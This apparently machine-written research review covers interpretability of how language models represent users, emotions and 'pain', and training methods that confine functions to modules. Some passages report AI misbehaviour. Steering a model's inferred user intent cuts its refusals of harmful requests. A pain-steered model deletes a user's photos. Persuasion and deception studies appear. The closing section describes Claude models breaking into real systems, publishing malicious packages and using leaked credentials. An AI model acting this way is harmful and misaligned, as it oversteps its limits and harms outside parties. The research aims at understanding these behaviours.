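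Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, and changed its answers by steering. But the best directions for reading an attribute weren't the best for steering. This can happen if, for example, the model stores the user's age in two units but uses only one of them when it answers. If the other unit is less noisy, the probe will give it more weight, and steering along the probe's direction will mostly change a unit that later layers don't use.

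It is also hard to tell whether a probe detects a fact about the user or only the user's choice of words. Viegas (2024), a member of the same group, raised this problem in a talk. The socioeconomic probe was 97 per cent accurate and classed someone who wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce" as wealthy, but it might only have responded to the name of an expensive car. One could check with a sentence such as "I wash Rolls-Royces for a living". Steering doesn't settle the question, because a direction for words associated with wealth could also make the model recommend better hotels. The group's later causal analysis, *What Kind of User Are You* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), still relied on synthetic conversations because data from real users were scarce.

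### Questioning the activations in plain language

A model can be wrong about its user, so the user's real attributes are a poor standard for judging whether a probe correctly reads the model's beliefs about the user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use what they call revealed beliefs. They add a question such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" to the conversation, and another language model judges what the answer implies about the user. The added question can influence the result. For example, when they asked Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was nearly always female.

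Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that answers questions about the original's activations. They generated prompts for 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises. In each, a system prompt gave the attribute, and the user's message asked something that depended on it. They kept cases where the model's answer matched the attribute, about 79,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. The decoder receives only the activations from the user's message, along with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

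Choi and colleagues also tested the decoders on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants filled in a survey about themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder matched the revealed belief about gender 73 per cent of the time and the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model directly. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder matched the actual gender only 47 per cent of the time, when random guessing between male and female would be right about half the time. Direct questions gave the actual gender 26 or 6 per cent of the time, depending on their form. The decoder is meant to report the model's inference, which may differ from the user's actual gender. But they found no unbiased way to measure the larger model's revealed beliefs on these conversations, so it is unclear how good that decoder is.

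To steer the model, the researchers adjusted its activations in 20 small steps until the decoder produced the output they wanted, then put these activations back into the original model. They compared a decoder that reads only layer 15 with one that reads every layer. The two read attributes about equally well. During steering, the output of both soon changed to the new attribute, but only the edits made with the all-layer decoder reliably changed the model's behaviour. Perhaps the model could still retrieve the original attribute at later tokens from the unedited layers below 15. The adjustment may also have found activations that changed the decoder's output without changing anything the model uses.

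The decoder also predicted the effects of edits to specific circuits, although it wasn't trained on such edits. This connects the user model to identifiable components, which probes alone can't do. Choi and colleagues accept that passing their tests doesn't single out one true internal representation. A follow-up paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), reduces the activations to a short list of concepts before a decoder answers, so people can see which concepts the answer depends on.

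### A user model in 128 numbers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, train one compact representation for both reading and steering. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes, and record the probability b it gives to each option.
2. Take the residual stream h at the end of the conversation, in one layer, and compress its 4,096 numbers to 128 with a learned table A, so that v = Ah.
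3. Give a second copy of the model the question without the conversation, and add Bv to its residual stream in the same layer, where B is another learned table.
4. Adjust A and B, leaving both copies of the model unchanged, until the second copy's probabilities b̂ match b.

The quantity to minimise is Σ b · log(b/b̂), summed over the options and averaged over conversations and attributes. If the model gives "university" 0.8 and "school" 0.2, but the second copy gives each 0.5, the sum is about 0.19. It is 0 when the probabilities match. The second copy never receives the conversation, so all its information about this user must come through v.

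Holmov and colleagues used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They tested how often a probe on v predicted the model's own most likely answer, and compared this with a probe on the full residual stream. For steering, they took the average v for one value of an attribute, such as "female", subtracted the average for another, and added the result through B. The last three columns give the share of the model's answers that changed:

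| Model | Probe accuracy, v | Probe accuracy, full stream | Changed, v | Changed, full stream | Changed, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 80% | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 79% | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 76% | 80% | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compression therefore reduces accuracy only slightly and makes steering much more effective. Part of the gain comes from B. When Holmov and colleagues replaced B with a random table of the same shape, steering became less effective for 85 of 86 pairs of attribute values in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo. This fits the earlier finding that good reading directions and good steering directions differ.

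The edits weren't very selective. In Llama, changing one attribute altered 78 per cent of answers about that attribute, but also an average of 37 per cent about the other twelve. Some spillover is reasonable, since a change in inferred income should affect inferred education. Still, 37 per cent is well above the effect of random directions, which changed 13 per cent of answers about the attribute they were meant to change. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. Llama may have one general representation of a friendly user rather than separate representations of these four attributes.

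Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts from artificial users that contained explicit statements such as "I don't have much money". On similar prompts, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. On natural conversations they scored 0.39 to 0.43, where guessing gets about 0.34. A direction found with artificial statements may therefore have little to do with what the model infers in ordinary use.

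### Refusal and the user's inferred intent

The most important result for safety is that the user intent Llama infers affects whether it refuses harmful requests. Llama refused 98 per cent of the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the inferred intent from adversarial to benign, leaving the requests unchanged, refusals fell to 62 per cent. Shifting the inferred gender or adding random directions of the same size lowered them only to 87 per cent, so about 25 points of the 36-point drop go beyond what a general disturbance would cause. Stronger steering didn't eliminate refusals, which suggests that the request itself still matters.

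They conclude that the model's view of its user is part of its safety mechanism. However, the intent direction comes from conversations that the model judged adversarial or benign, and these differ in what users requested as well as in who the users seemed to be. The direction may partly represent how harmful a request is, and neither control tests for this. It is also nearly the same as the directions for trust and friendliness, so the effect may not be specific to intent. To isolate intent, researchers could derive the direction from identical requests by different users, such as the same question about overdoses from a nurse and from someone who has threatened a relative.

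In a separate test on 390 prompts, the position of v along the intent direction predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether Llama would refuse. This is weaker evidence, because a harmful question makes the user look worse and can also trigger a refusal whatever the user's intent.

### The same geometry in three models

Holmov and colleagues compared the three models' user vectors with centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its common linear form, this is

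CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold two models' vectors for the same conversations, with the averages subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The three pairs of models scored 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data.

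They then fitted a single rotation to map user vectors from one model to another, and tested it on conversations where the two models had made different inferences. After the transfer, the second model's probe gave the first model's inference in 53 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. The test didn't check whether the transferred vectors change the second model's behaviour. Some of the resemblance between the models' vectors also comes from the setup, because all three sets had to support answers to the same 13 questions about the same conversations.

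The vectors within each model were also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their common centre. The probes applied to this centre predict a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral user with benign intentions, though only the benign intent is predicted with high confidence. These results don't show whether the models compute these inferences in similar parts, because two models can arrange the same information similarly but produce it with very different neurons.

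### Directions for emotions

Researchers find emotion directions in much the same way. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses 7,417 texts from GoEmotions, a set of online comments with emotion labels, to find directions for eight emotions:

vₑ = μₑ − (1/7) Σ μ_f

where μₑ is the average activation for emotion e and the sum runs over the other seven emotions. The eight directions always add up to zero, because each average appears once with weight 1 and seven times with weight −1/7. They therefore can't be eight independent quantities, however the model works. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a similar recipe for six emotions in Qwen3-32B, and its researchers decline to treat the correlated directions as separate mechanisms. Their prosocial and antisocial versions of the model differed on all six directions, and strong steering changed how much the models transferred to others. Even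 so, they concluded that neither result explained what training had done.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the components that produce emotion directions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 480 descriptions of everyday events and told it to respond to each with one of six emotions at a time: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event, they averaged the activations across the six emotions and subtracted that average from each activation, which removes what the event contributes regardless of emotion. They then averaged the results over events to get one direction per emotion at each layer. Adding these directions in layers 11 to 20 made the model express the intended emotion in 91 per cent of new cases, without any instruction about emotion.

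These directions concern the emotion in the model's own writing, which may have little to do with recognising a user's emotion. They could also represent the instruction to write angrily rather than anger itself, since every prompt used to find them named the emotion. This interpretation is supported by the fact that a probe separated the six emotions perfectly even in the first layer, where the model has done very little processing.

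To find the neurons involved, Wang and colleagues calculated how much each one adds along the direction:

contribution = g · (u · vₑ)

where g is the neuron's activation and u is the pattern it writes into the residual stream. If g is 2 and u · vₑ is 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6. For attention heads, they set each head's output to zero and measured how far the emotion reading fell. Zeroing the top two to four neurons in every layer lowered the reading sharply, and zeroing up to 128 lowered it only slightly more. A few heads per layer had a similarly large effect.

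This looks like a small module, but the test is partly circular. Wang and colleagues chose the neurons because they write along the emotion direction, then measured the damage as a drop along the same direction, so some drop was guaranteed whatever else the neurons do. Activating the selected neurons and heads was a more informative test. It produced the intended emotion in 99.65 per cent of test cases, compared with 98.96 per cent for direct instructions. These parts can therefore produce emotional text, though they may also serve other purposes. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had picked "emotion neurons" by their activity, and that masking those neurons had inconsistent or trivial effects.

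*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier heads process particular groups of emotions, while later heads process all of them. Some earlier neurons encode causes such as "killing", and later ones encode the resulting emotion, such as "angry". If this also holds for language models, the parts specific to anger would handle only the first stage of processing, and anger would share the later stages with other emotions.

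### Whose pain the "pain axis" represents

An emotion can belong to the user, to a character or to the assistant the model is playing. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, examined this distinction for pain in 25 models. They looked for a direction that separates sentences about pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, from sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. When they applied it to conversations, the average reading was 0.43 standard deviations above the mean when the user insulted, manipulated or threatened the model, 0.35 below it in neutral conversations, and 0.60 below it when the user described their own suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern, with higher readings for the user's suffering.

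The direction's similarity to general unpleasantness depends on how researchers construct it. The original method subtracts negative emotion along with the other controls, and it gave a cosine similarity of 0.21 to the negative-emotion direction. The similarity was 0.77 when both directions used only neutral text as the baseline.

When Tagliabue and colleagues steered a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with the pain direction, it chose to delete the user's photos rather than turn on a lamp 83 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under a sadness direction, 8 per cent under random ones and never without steering. They first argued that models would harm people to relieve their simulated pain, but dropped this claim in a later revision, according to Salvaggio's *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (2026). In the current version of the paper, steering made the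 model less likely to press a button that offered free relief (56 per cent, down from 86). When asked which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one as both on 52 per cent of prompts, so the steered choices don't seem to express a preference.

The direction also seems to have much less influence in ordinary use. In 140 conversations where users mistreated the model and the direction was not artificially added, the model had 560 opportunities to choose the harmful button and never did.

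The dispute is mainly about what the direction represents. Lake (2026) points out in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* that the study doesn't show that AI can suffer. Salvaggio suggests that the direction may track whoever is about to speak, which would explain why an insult to the model raises the reading and a user's broken arm doesn't. Tagliabue and colleagues agree that their results can't rule this out. Others have argued that the direction only represents pain as a topic.

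Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested the topic explanation in three models. First-person sentences about pain moved the reading about twice as far as matching third-person ones, so the direction carries some information about whose pain it is. But when Ferrara aimed the same insults at the assistant, a coworker or the user, insults to the assistant gave the highest reading in some early and middle layers, while insults to other people did so in most later ones. A claim that the model separates its own pain from other people's would therefore have to specify the layer.

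Ferrara also added the pain direction while the models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. At about the strength used in the original experiments, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports, but a probe on their activations could distinguish the added pain direction from an added sadness direction with at least 98 per cent accuracy. So a direction can be easy for a probe to detect, and strong enough to change behaviour, without being available to whatever parts of the model produce its self-reports.

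### From a direction to a part that computes it

Suppose a user's education is spread evenly over the 4,096 entries of the residual stream. Ablating 41 of these entries would remove only about 1 per cent of the reading, and would disturb every other feature that uses them. Researchers can instead erase the direction itself:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. This changes all 4,096 entries slightly and leaves perpendicular features untouched. The information can therefore be easy to isolate even if no set of units is. A small group of neurons might compute the direction and do little else, or thousands of neurons might each add a little while mostly doing other work. Probing and steering give the same results in both cases.

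To find out which is true, researchers would first have to identify the neurons and heads that write the direction, as Wang and colleagues did for emotions, and check whether a few of them account for most of it. They would then ablate those components in new, natural conversations and measure the model's answers instead of the probe's output. As a control, they would ablate components that write equally strongly to the residual stream but along other directions. Ablating the identified components should not change the model's inferences about unrelated attributes, which the edits by Holmov and colleagues often did.

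A module for the user would also have to be separate from whatever handles facts about other people. A double dissociation would be good evidence of this. One user might write "I'm a nurse" and another "My sister is a nurse". Ablating one set of components should stop the model from adapting its medical advice to the first user, and ablating another should stop it from recalling the sister's job, with each ablation leaving the other ability intact. If both abilities failed together, the components would belong to a general system for keeping track of people.

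The same approach would work for emotions. Researchers could pair an angry user with a calm assistant, and a calm user with an assistant told to sound angry. A part that recognises the user's anger should matter only in the first case, and a part that produces angry text only in the second.

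## Training networks so that functions separate

The methods described so far all look for modules in a network after training. The alternative is to change the training so that functions form in known parts of the network. Some researchers only separate the parts and let training determine what each one does. Others also choose each part's function in advance, which has produced much more specialised modules.

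### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define the clusterability of a layer as the share of its squared weights that lies inside clusters:

C = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² · [i and j in the same cluster] / Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Wᵢⱼ is the weight between neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, and the bracket is 1 if the two neurons share a cluster and 0 otherwise. Squaring makes large weights count for more. Suppose a layer has two equal clusters, with every weight 3 inside a cluster and 1 between clusters. C is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, although only three quarters of the total weight is inside clusters. For k equal clusters and randomly arranged weights, C is about 1/k.

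They first clustered ordinary networks, using a version of the spectral method that Filan and colleagues had combined with n-cut. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.24 with four clusters, compared with 0.25 by chance. The algorithm can miss better splits, but clusters this enmeshed are poor candidates for separate study.

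They then rewarded clusterability during training by minimising

L = L_CE − λ Σ C

where L_CE is the usual prediction error, the sum runs over the weight matrices to be split, and λ sets how strongly training favours separation. They simply divide the neurons into equal consecutive blocks, because starting from spectral clusters brought no lasting benefit. The clusters therefore have no functions to begin with.

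Golechha and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers, a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, two small language models trained on Wikipedia text, and a Gemma model trained on chemistry questions. With four clusters, two passes of fine-tuning raised Pythia's clusterability from 0.24 to 0.97. The addition transformer solved its task completely with every component fully split.

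*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* reports that the clusters specialise. In the CIFAR-10 network, for example, one cluster could recognise deer with the others switched off, and the network failed on deer without that cluster. But the paper gives these results only for the clustered network, so they don't show that clustering caused the specialisation. The final version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that clustered models are no more specialised than ordinary ones, though the clustered models have smaller circuits.

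One result for GPT-2 small could be read as evidence that the clusters are specialised or that they are interchangeable. The researchers switched off three of the model's four clusters at a time and checked which predictions survived. According to the main text, most predictions in the clustered model need only one or two clusters, which would suggest specialisation. According to an appendix, however, the figures count how many clusters fail when used alone, so a count of one means that any of the other three is enough by itself. The appendix is more credible because it describes the actual calculation, and its reading suggests that the clusters are largely interchangeable.

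The finding about circuits is better supported. When Golechha and colleagues pruned the CIFAR-10 networks down to the weights needed for one label, the unclustered network's circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters than the clustered network's. Part of this difference may result from the clustering itself, because dividing a layer into four equal clusters with no connections between them leaves only a quarter of its weights.

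They also argue that clustering limits superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so four clusters of 16 neurons have room for far fewer features than one layer of 64. This should make the features easier to list, but it also reduces how much the layer can represent.

### Experts with no assigned jobs

Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts by design. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives the standard calculation for a token's vector x:

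s = W_r x + b_r

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

The vector s holds the router's score for every expert. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights pᵢ come from the chosen experts' scores, rescaled to add up to 1.

The experts' specialities are often quite superficial. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), the labels for experts in one layer of the model ERNIE-4.5-21B include newlines and indentation at the start of a block of text, and fragments of chemical and geological names. Specialisation also depends on routing. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experts tend to divide by topic when the router selects experts once for a whole input, and more finely when it selects them for each token.

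Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts form functional modules in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. For each of three languages and three skills, they chose the 16 experts that the router most favoured for that kind of text. They recorded their hypotheses before ablating anything, then forced the router to pass over each group and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. A group counted as a module if it did more harm to its own texts than random groups of 16 experts, and at most a third as much harm to any other language or skill:

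| Experts for | Rise on own texts | Threshold from random groups | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

A rise of 1.80 means that the model gives the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability. Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed on the raw figures, but Spanish passed by only 0.002 and code failed by only 0.009. Once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error, only Arabic passed. The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. Ablating the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics questions and 11 on general questions, so the effect on accuracy wasn't selective,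 though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

The method may have missed some modules. Salomone and colleagues appear to define each group by 16 expert numbers and ablate the experts with those numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so choosing experts separately in each layer might give cleaner groups. Other models may also be more modular than Command A+. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts favoured for different languages overlapped by 60 per cent, and those for languages and tasks by only 19 per cent. In Command A+, the experts favoured for different languages overlapped by 49 per cent, and those for languages and skills by 40 per cent.

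### Assigning a job to each expert

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) choose each module's function themselves. They start from a trained language model and make four copies of each layer, called experts. Each copy includes the layer's attention part, which most mixture-of-experts models share between experts. The language, logic and social experts correspond to the brain's language, multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks, respectively. The fourth, the world expert, corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. A router sends each token to one expert per layer.

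Training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns each sentence in 3,055 worked answers to one of the four experts, and only that expert learns from the sentence.
2. The researchers freeze the experts and train the router on the same answers, letting it mix the two highest-scoring experts for each token.
3. They train the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and nothing to keep the experts apart.

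The experts kept their roles throughout the third stage, although it used about 300 times as many examples as the first. The finished model sends most mathematical tokens to the logic expert and most tokens about feelings to the social expert. Early layers mainly use the language expert.

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the conference version, reports the same pattern for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the logic expert does mathematical work that the other experts can't take over. Finding such a part in an ordinary model would be more surprising, since the researchers trained this logic expert on mathematics, including 100 problems from one of the two test collections.

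The assigned roles don't seem to reduce accuracy. These are average scores on six benchmarks from the 2025 version:

| Starting model | No experts | Four experts, random labels | Four experts, brain-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 |

The model with random labels is the fairer comparison because it has the same number of parameters. The advantage isn't uniform, since the specialised Llama model scored slightly lower than the one without experts on school word problems (34.7 against 35.7). The main drawback is that the model stores four copies of every layer in memory, although each token uses only one.

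### Confining a capability to chosen weights

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from each training example. The backward pass normally computes the gradient for a component v by adding up its effects through every later component u that it feeds into. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each term by a number α that depends on the example:

G(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

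Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting some to 0 stops the weights behind those connections from learning. The prediction still uses the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, in layers 6 to 18, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only the first entry of the residual stream. Afterwards that entry also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had applied this restriction only to "California". They call this absorption. Once the chosen part of the model has a useful feature, the model can use it on related text that nobody has labelled. This reduces the model's errors on that text, so training does less to teach the other weights the same feature.

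Absorption matters for removing dangerous knowledge because developers will never label all the relevant text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with a design in which labelled text trains one expert and everything else trains another. When some of the target stories lacked labels, ablating the first expert didn't remove the ability to predict them, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but it also harmed performance on other stories more.

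Its main successor is selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and treat training examples in three ways:

- Examples labelled as the target subject update only the reserved weights.
- Examples labelled as other subjects run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to do without them.
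- Unlabelled examples train the whole network normally.

After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, it removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, even when articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science were filtered out too. The method needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge. Relearning biology to its original level took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

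### Leaks between modules

A function leaks if weights outside its module also learn it, or if other functions come to depend on the module. Shilov and colleagues measured the first kind of leakage in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. As the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked from unlabelled stories into the other weights. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than Command A+.

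The second kind of leak was severe when Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Ablating those neurons raised the error by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model depended on them for much more than virology. After the researchers briefly retrained the model on web text and two biology texts, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The final model had therefore lost more biology than general ability, but the neurons were not a clean module when the researchers removed them. Selective gradient masking should reduce this problem because it runs other subjects without the reserved weights during training.

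The brain-based experts depend on one another too. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the language expert usually reduced scores to the level of guessing, although scores on mathematics written mostly in symbols fell less. Removing the world expert also lowered scores on questions classed as social. These include recommending films and judging sentences about sport, which both need factual knowledge, so part of this apparent dependence may come from how GPT-4o sorted the questions.

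Imposing modules on a network helps researchers find a function more than it helps them explain it. The clustered addition model seems to use the same algorithm as an ordinary one, so researchers would still have to work out that algorithm, though with fewer connections to search. Developers must also choose the modules in advance, so a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated won't have its own module.

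Models with known modules can also be used to test the search methods. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied their localizers to the 1-billion-parameter models. The language localizer mostly selected units in the language expert, and the localizer based on hard and easy sums mostly selected units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localizer, which uses ten pairs of stories, missed the social expert, even though that expert's training had included several hundred false-belief examples. So if this localizer fails to find a theory-of-mind module in an ordinary model, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

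## The case for studying the parts that model people first

One proposal for choosing what to study in detail is to start with whatever the model uses to represent the people it deals with. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deceiving or manipulating someone usually requires representing what that person believes.
2. A model does this work in a part that researchers can identify.
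3. An hour of detailed study there teaches more about dangerous behaviour than an hour spent elsewhere.
4. So researchers should study that part early.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument combines three older proposals, none of which recommended this order of study. In 2021, Richard Ngo pointed out that knowing which brain region handles a skill often doesn't explain the skill, but makes later research on it much easier. Ngo expected the same of neural networks. Ngo also thought that if developers could find the module behind an unwanted kind of thinking, they could set its weights to zero and retrain the network, which might restore the useful abilities without rebuilding the module. Another of Ngo's suggestions was to train agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour forms a module that developers can remove. Gradient routing later made a related idea practical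 for chosen subjects. Ngo's examples of modules to remove were goal-directed agency and perhaps deception, not models of people.

The concern about models of people comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and the people checking the design approve of it. If the system knows little about people, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it can predict what people will approve of, the design may only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them, because it could predict which mistakes its overseers will make. They wanted more research on systems that don't model people at all, though they admitted that such systems would be hard to put to use. Language models can't avoid modeling people because they learn from human writing,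 so the next best option is to study that model.

Quintin Pope's 2021 proposal was to extract such a part and use it. One network would learn to pick a small subnetwork out of a large model, for example the part that encodes human values. The subnetwork would then go between newly added layers, and the combination would train briefly on a target task and on several unrelated ones. The network doing the picking would receive the reward

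R = F(target) − a · average F(unrelated tasks) − b · size

where F is the score after this training, and a and b set the strength of the penalties. Suppose one subnetwork scores 0.90 on the target and 0.80 on the unrelated tasks, and another of the same size scores 0.85 and 0.50. With a = 1, the second earns 0.35 more than its size penalty and the first only 0.10, so the more specialised one wins. A high reward would show that the subnetwork is easy to adapt to the task, but not that the original model uses it that way. A part that predicts what people value would also be as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

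### Misleading people without modelling them

The first premise has a long history in psychology. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites a 1983 argument that a deceiver has to represent the victim's false belief, because creating that belief is a step in the plan.

But an output can mislead without any such plan. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit even though nothing in the system represents the listener. One test for such a representation is to change what the listener knows and see whether the model's preference for the misleading answer changes. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, it sometimes did. In other cases, the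 behaviour looked deceptive but didn't come from the mechanism people might attribute to it.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested how far persuasion depends on knowing the other person's mind. A persuader had to get a target to choose proposal A out of three by revealing facts selectively. The target preferred C at first and would prefer B if it learned everything, but the right two facts would lead it to A. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 65 per cent of games when it was told what the target knew and valued, but in only 6 per cent when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders succeeded in 22 per cent of games in the first condition and 29 per cent in the second. The researchers put chance at 10 per cent.

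When people played the target, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of the games in which it had to ask, compared with 34 per cent for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can work without explicit reasoning about minds, for instance through rhetoric. But people may volunteer what they value, which the program never did, so o3 could still have been modelling its target. Against the program, o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, so its problem may have been poor planning rather than an inability to represent beliefs. o3 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may ask better questions.

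The first premise is therefore plausible for lies that a model tailors to a particular listener, doubtful for persuasion in general, and false for accidental falsehoods such as invented citations.

### A human name for the model's machinery

The second premise has the least support. The experiments on theory of mind mostly found small mechanisms that also serve other tasks, not one part for modelling people. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's representation of what someone else believes changes with irrelevant details of the prompt, while its representation of the true situation is fairly stable.

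The label "theory of mind" may be the problem, because it names a human ability and training need not divide a model's work along the same lines. Sahin and colleagues found attention heads that divide the work into detecting an outdated record and fetching the answer. When both the belief's accuracy and the right answer changed, the heads' effects closely matched the sum of their effects when each changed alone (a correlation of 0.98). The heads that fetched the answer were also much the same in a story with no characters (a correlation of 0.91).

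The best reply is to start from the dangerous behaviour instead of the label. Suppose a model selling a used car hides a fault from a buyer who hasn't read the inspection report, but not from one who has. Attribution patching on this pair of prompts should point to parts that connect what the buyer knows to the lie, whatever else those parts do. Sahin and colleagues traced a similar connection in a harmless setting. When they removed the direction that separates false-belief prompts from true-belief ones, later heads attended more to where the object really was than to where the character had last seen it.

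This reply also makes the second premise easier to satisfy. Ngo's plan to remove a module requires a part that does little else, but a part can be studied as long as it is small enough to find and explain. A few dozen shared heads may well be small enough.

### The same machinery in ordinary conversation

Tutoring and deceiving someone both require working out what that person believes. If a model relies on the same representation of the user for helpful and deceptive replies, activity in that representation is not a sign of deception. Removing it would make the model a worse assistant and perhaps a less safe one, since Llama refused fewer harmful requests when researchers changed the intent it inferred. Human oversight creates a similar difficulty, because a system that learns from people's judgments of its reasoning is likely to learn about those people too.

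A defender of the argument can reply that the aim is to study the user model, not to remove it. Researchers could keep the user's false belief the same in two prompts and change only the model's incentive, so that its task in one is to correct the belief and in the other it benefits from leaving the belief uncorrected. Any difference inside the model would lie mainly in the parts that use the belief, which are easier to trace once researchers know where the model stores it. On this view, the user model is a good place to start, even though the step that makes a reply dangerous happens elsewhere.

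### Break-ins that needed little knowledge of people

Some serious harm has little to do with what anyone believes. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

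Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. When separate copies of Mythos 5 examined each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model judged in its written reasoning that about 1 per cent did. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its attack, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as without them.

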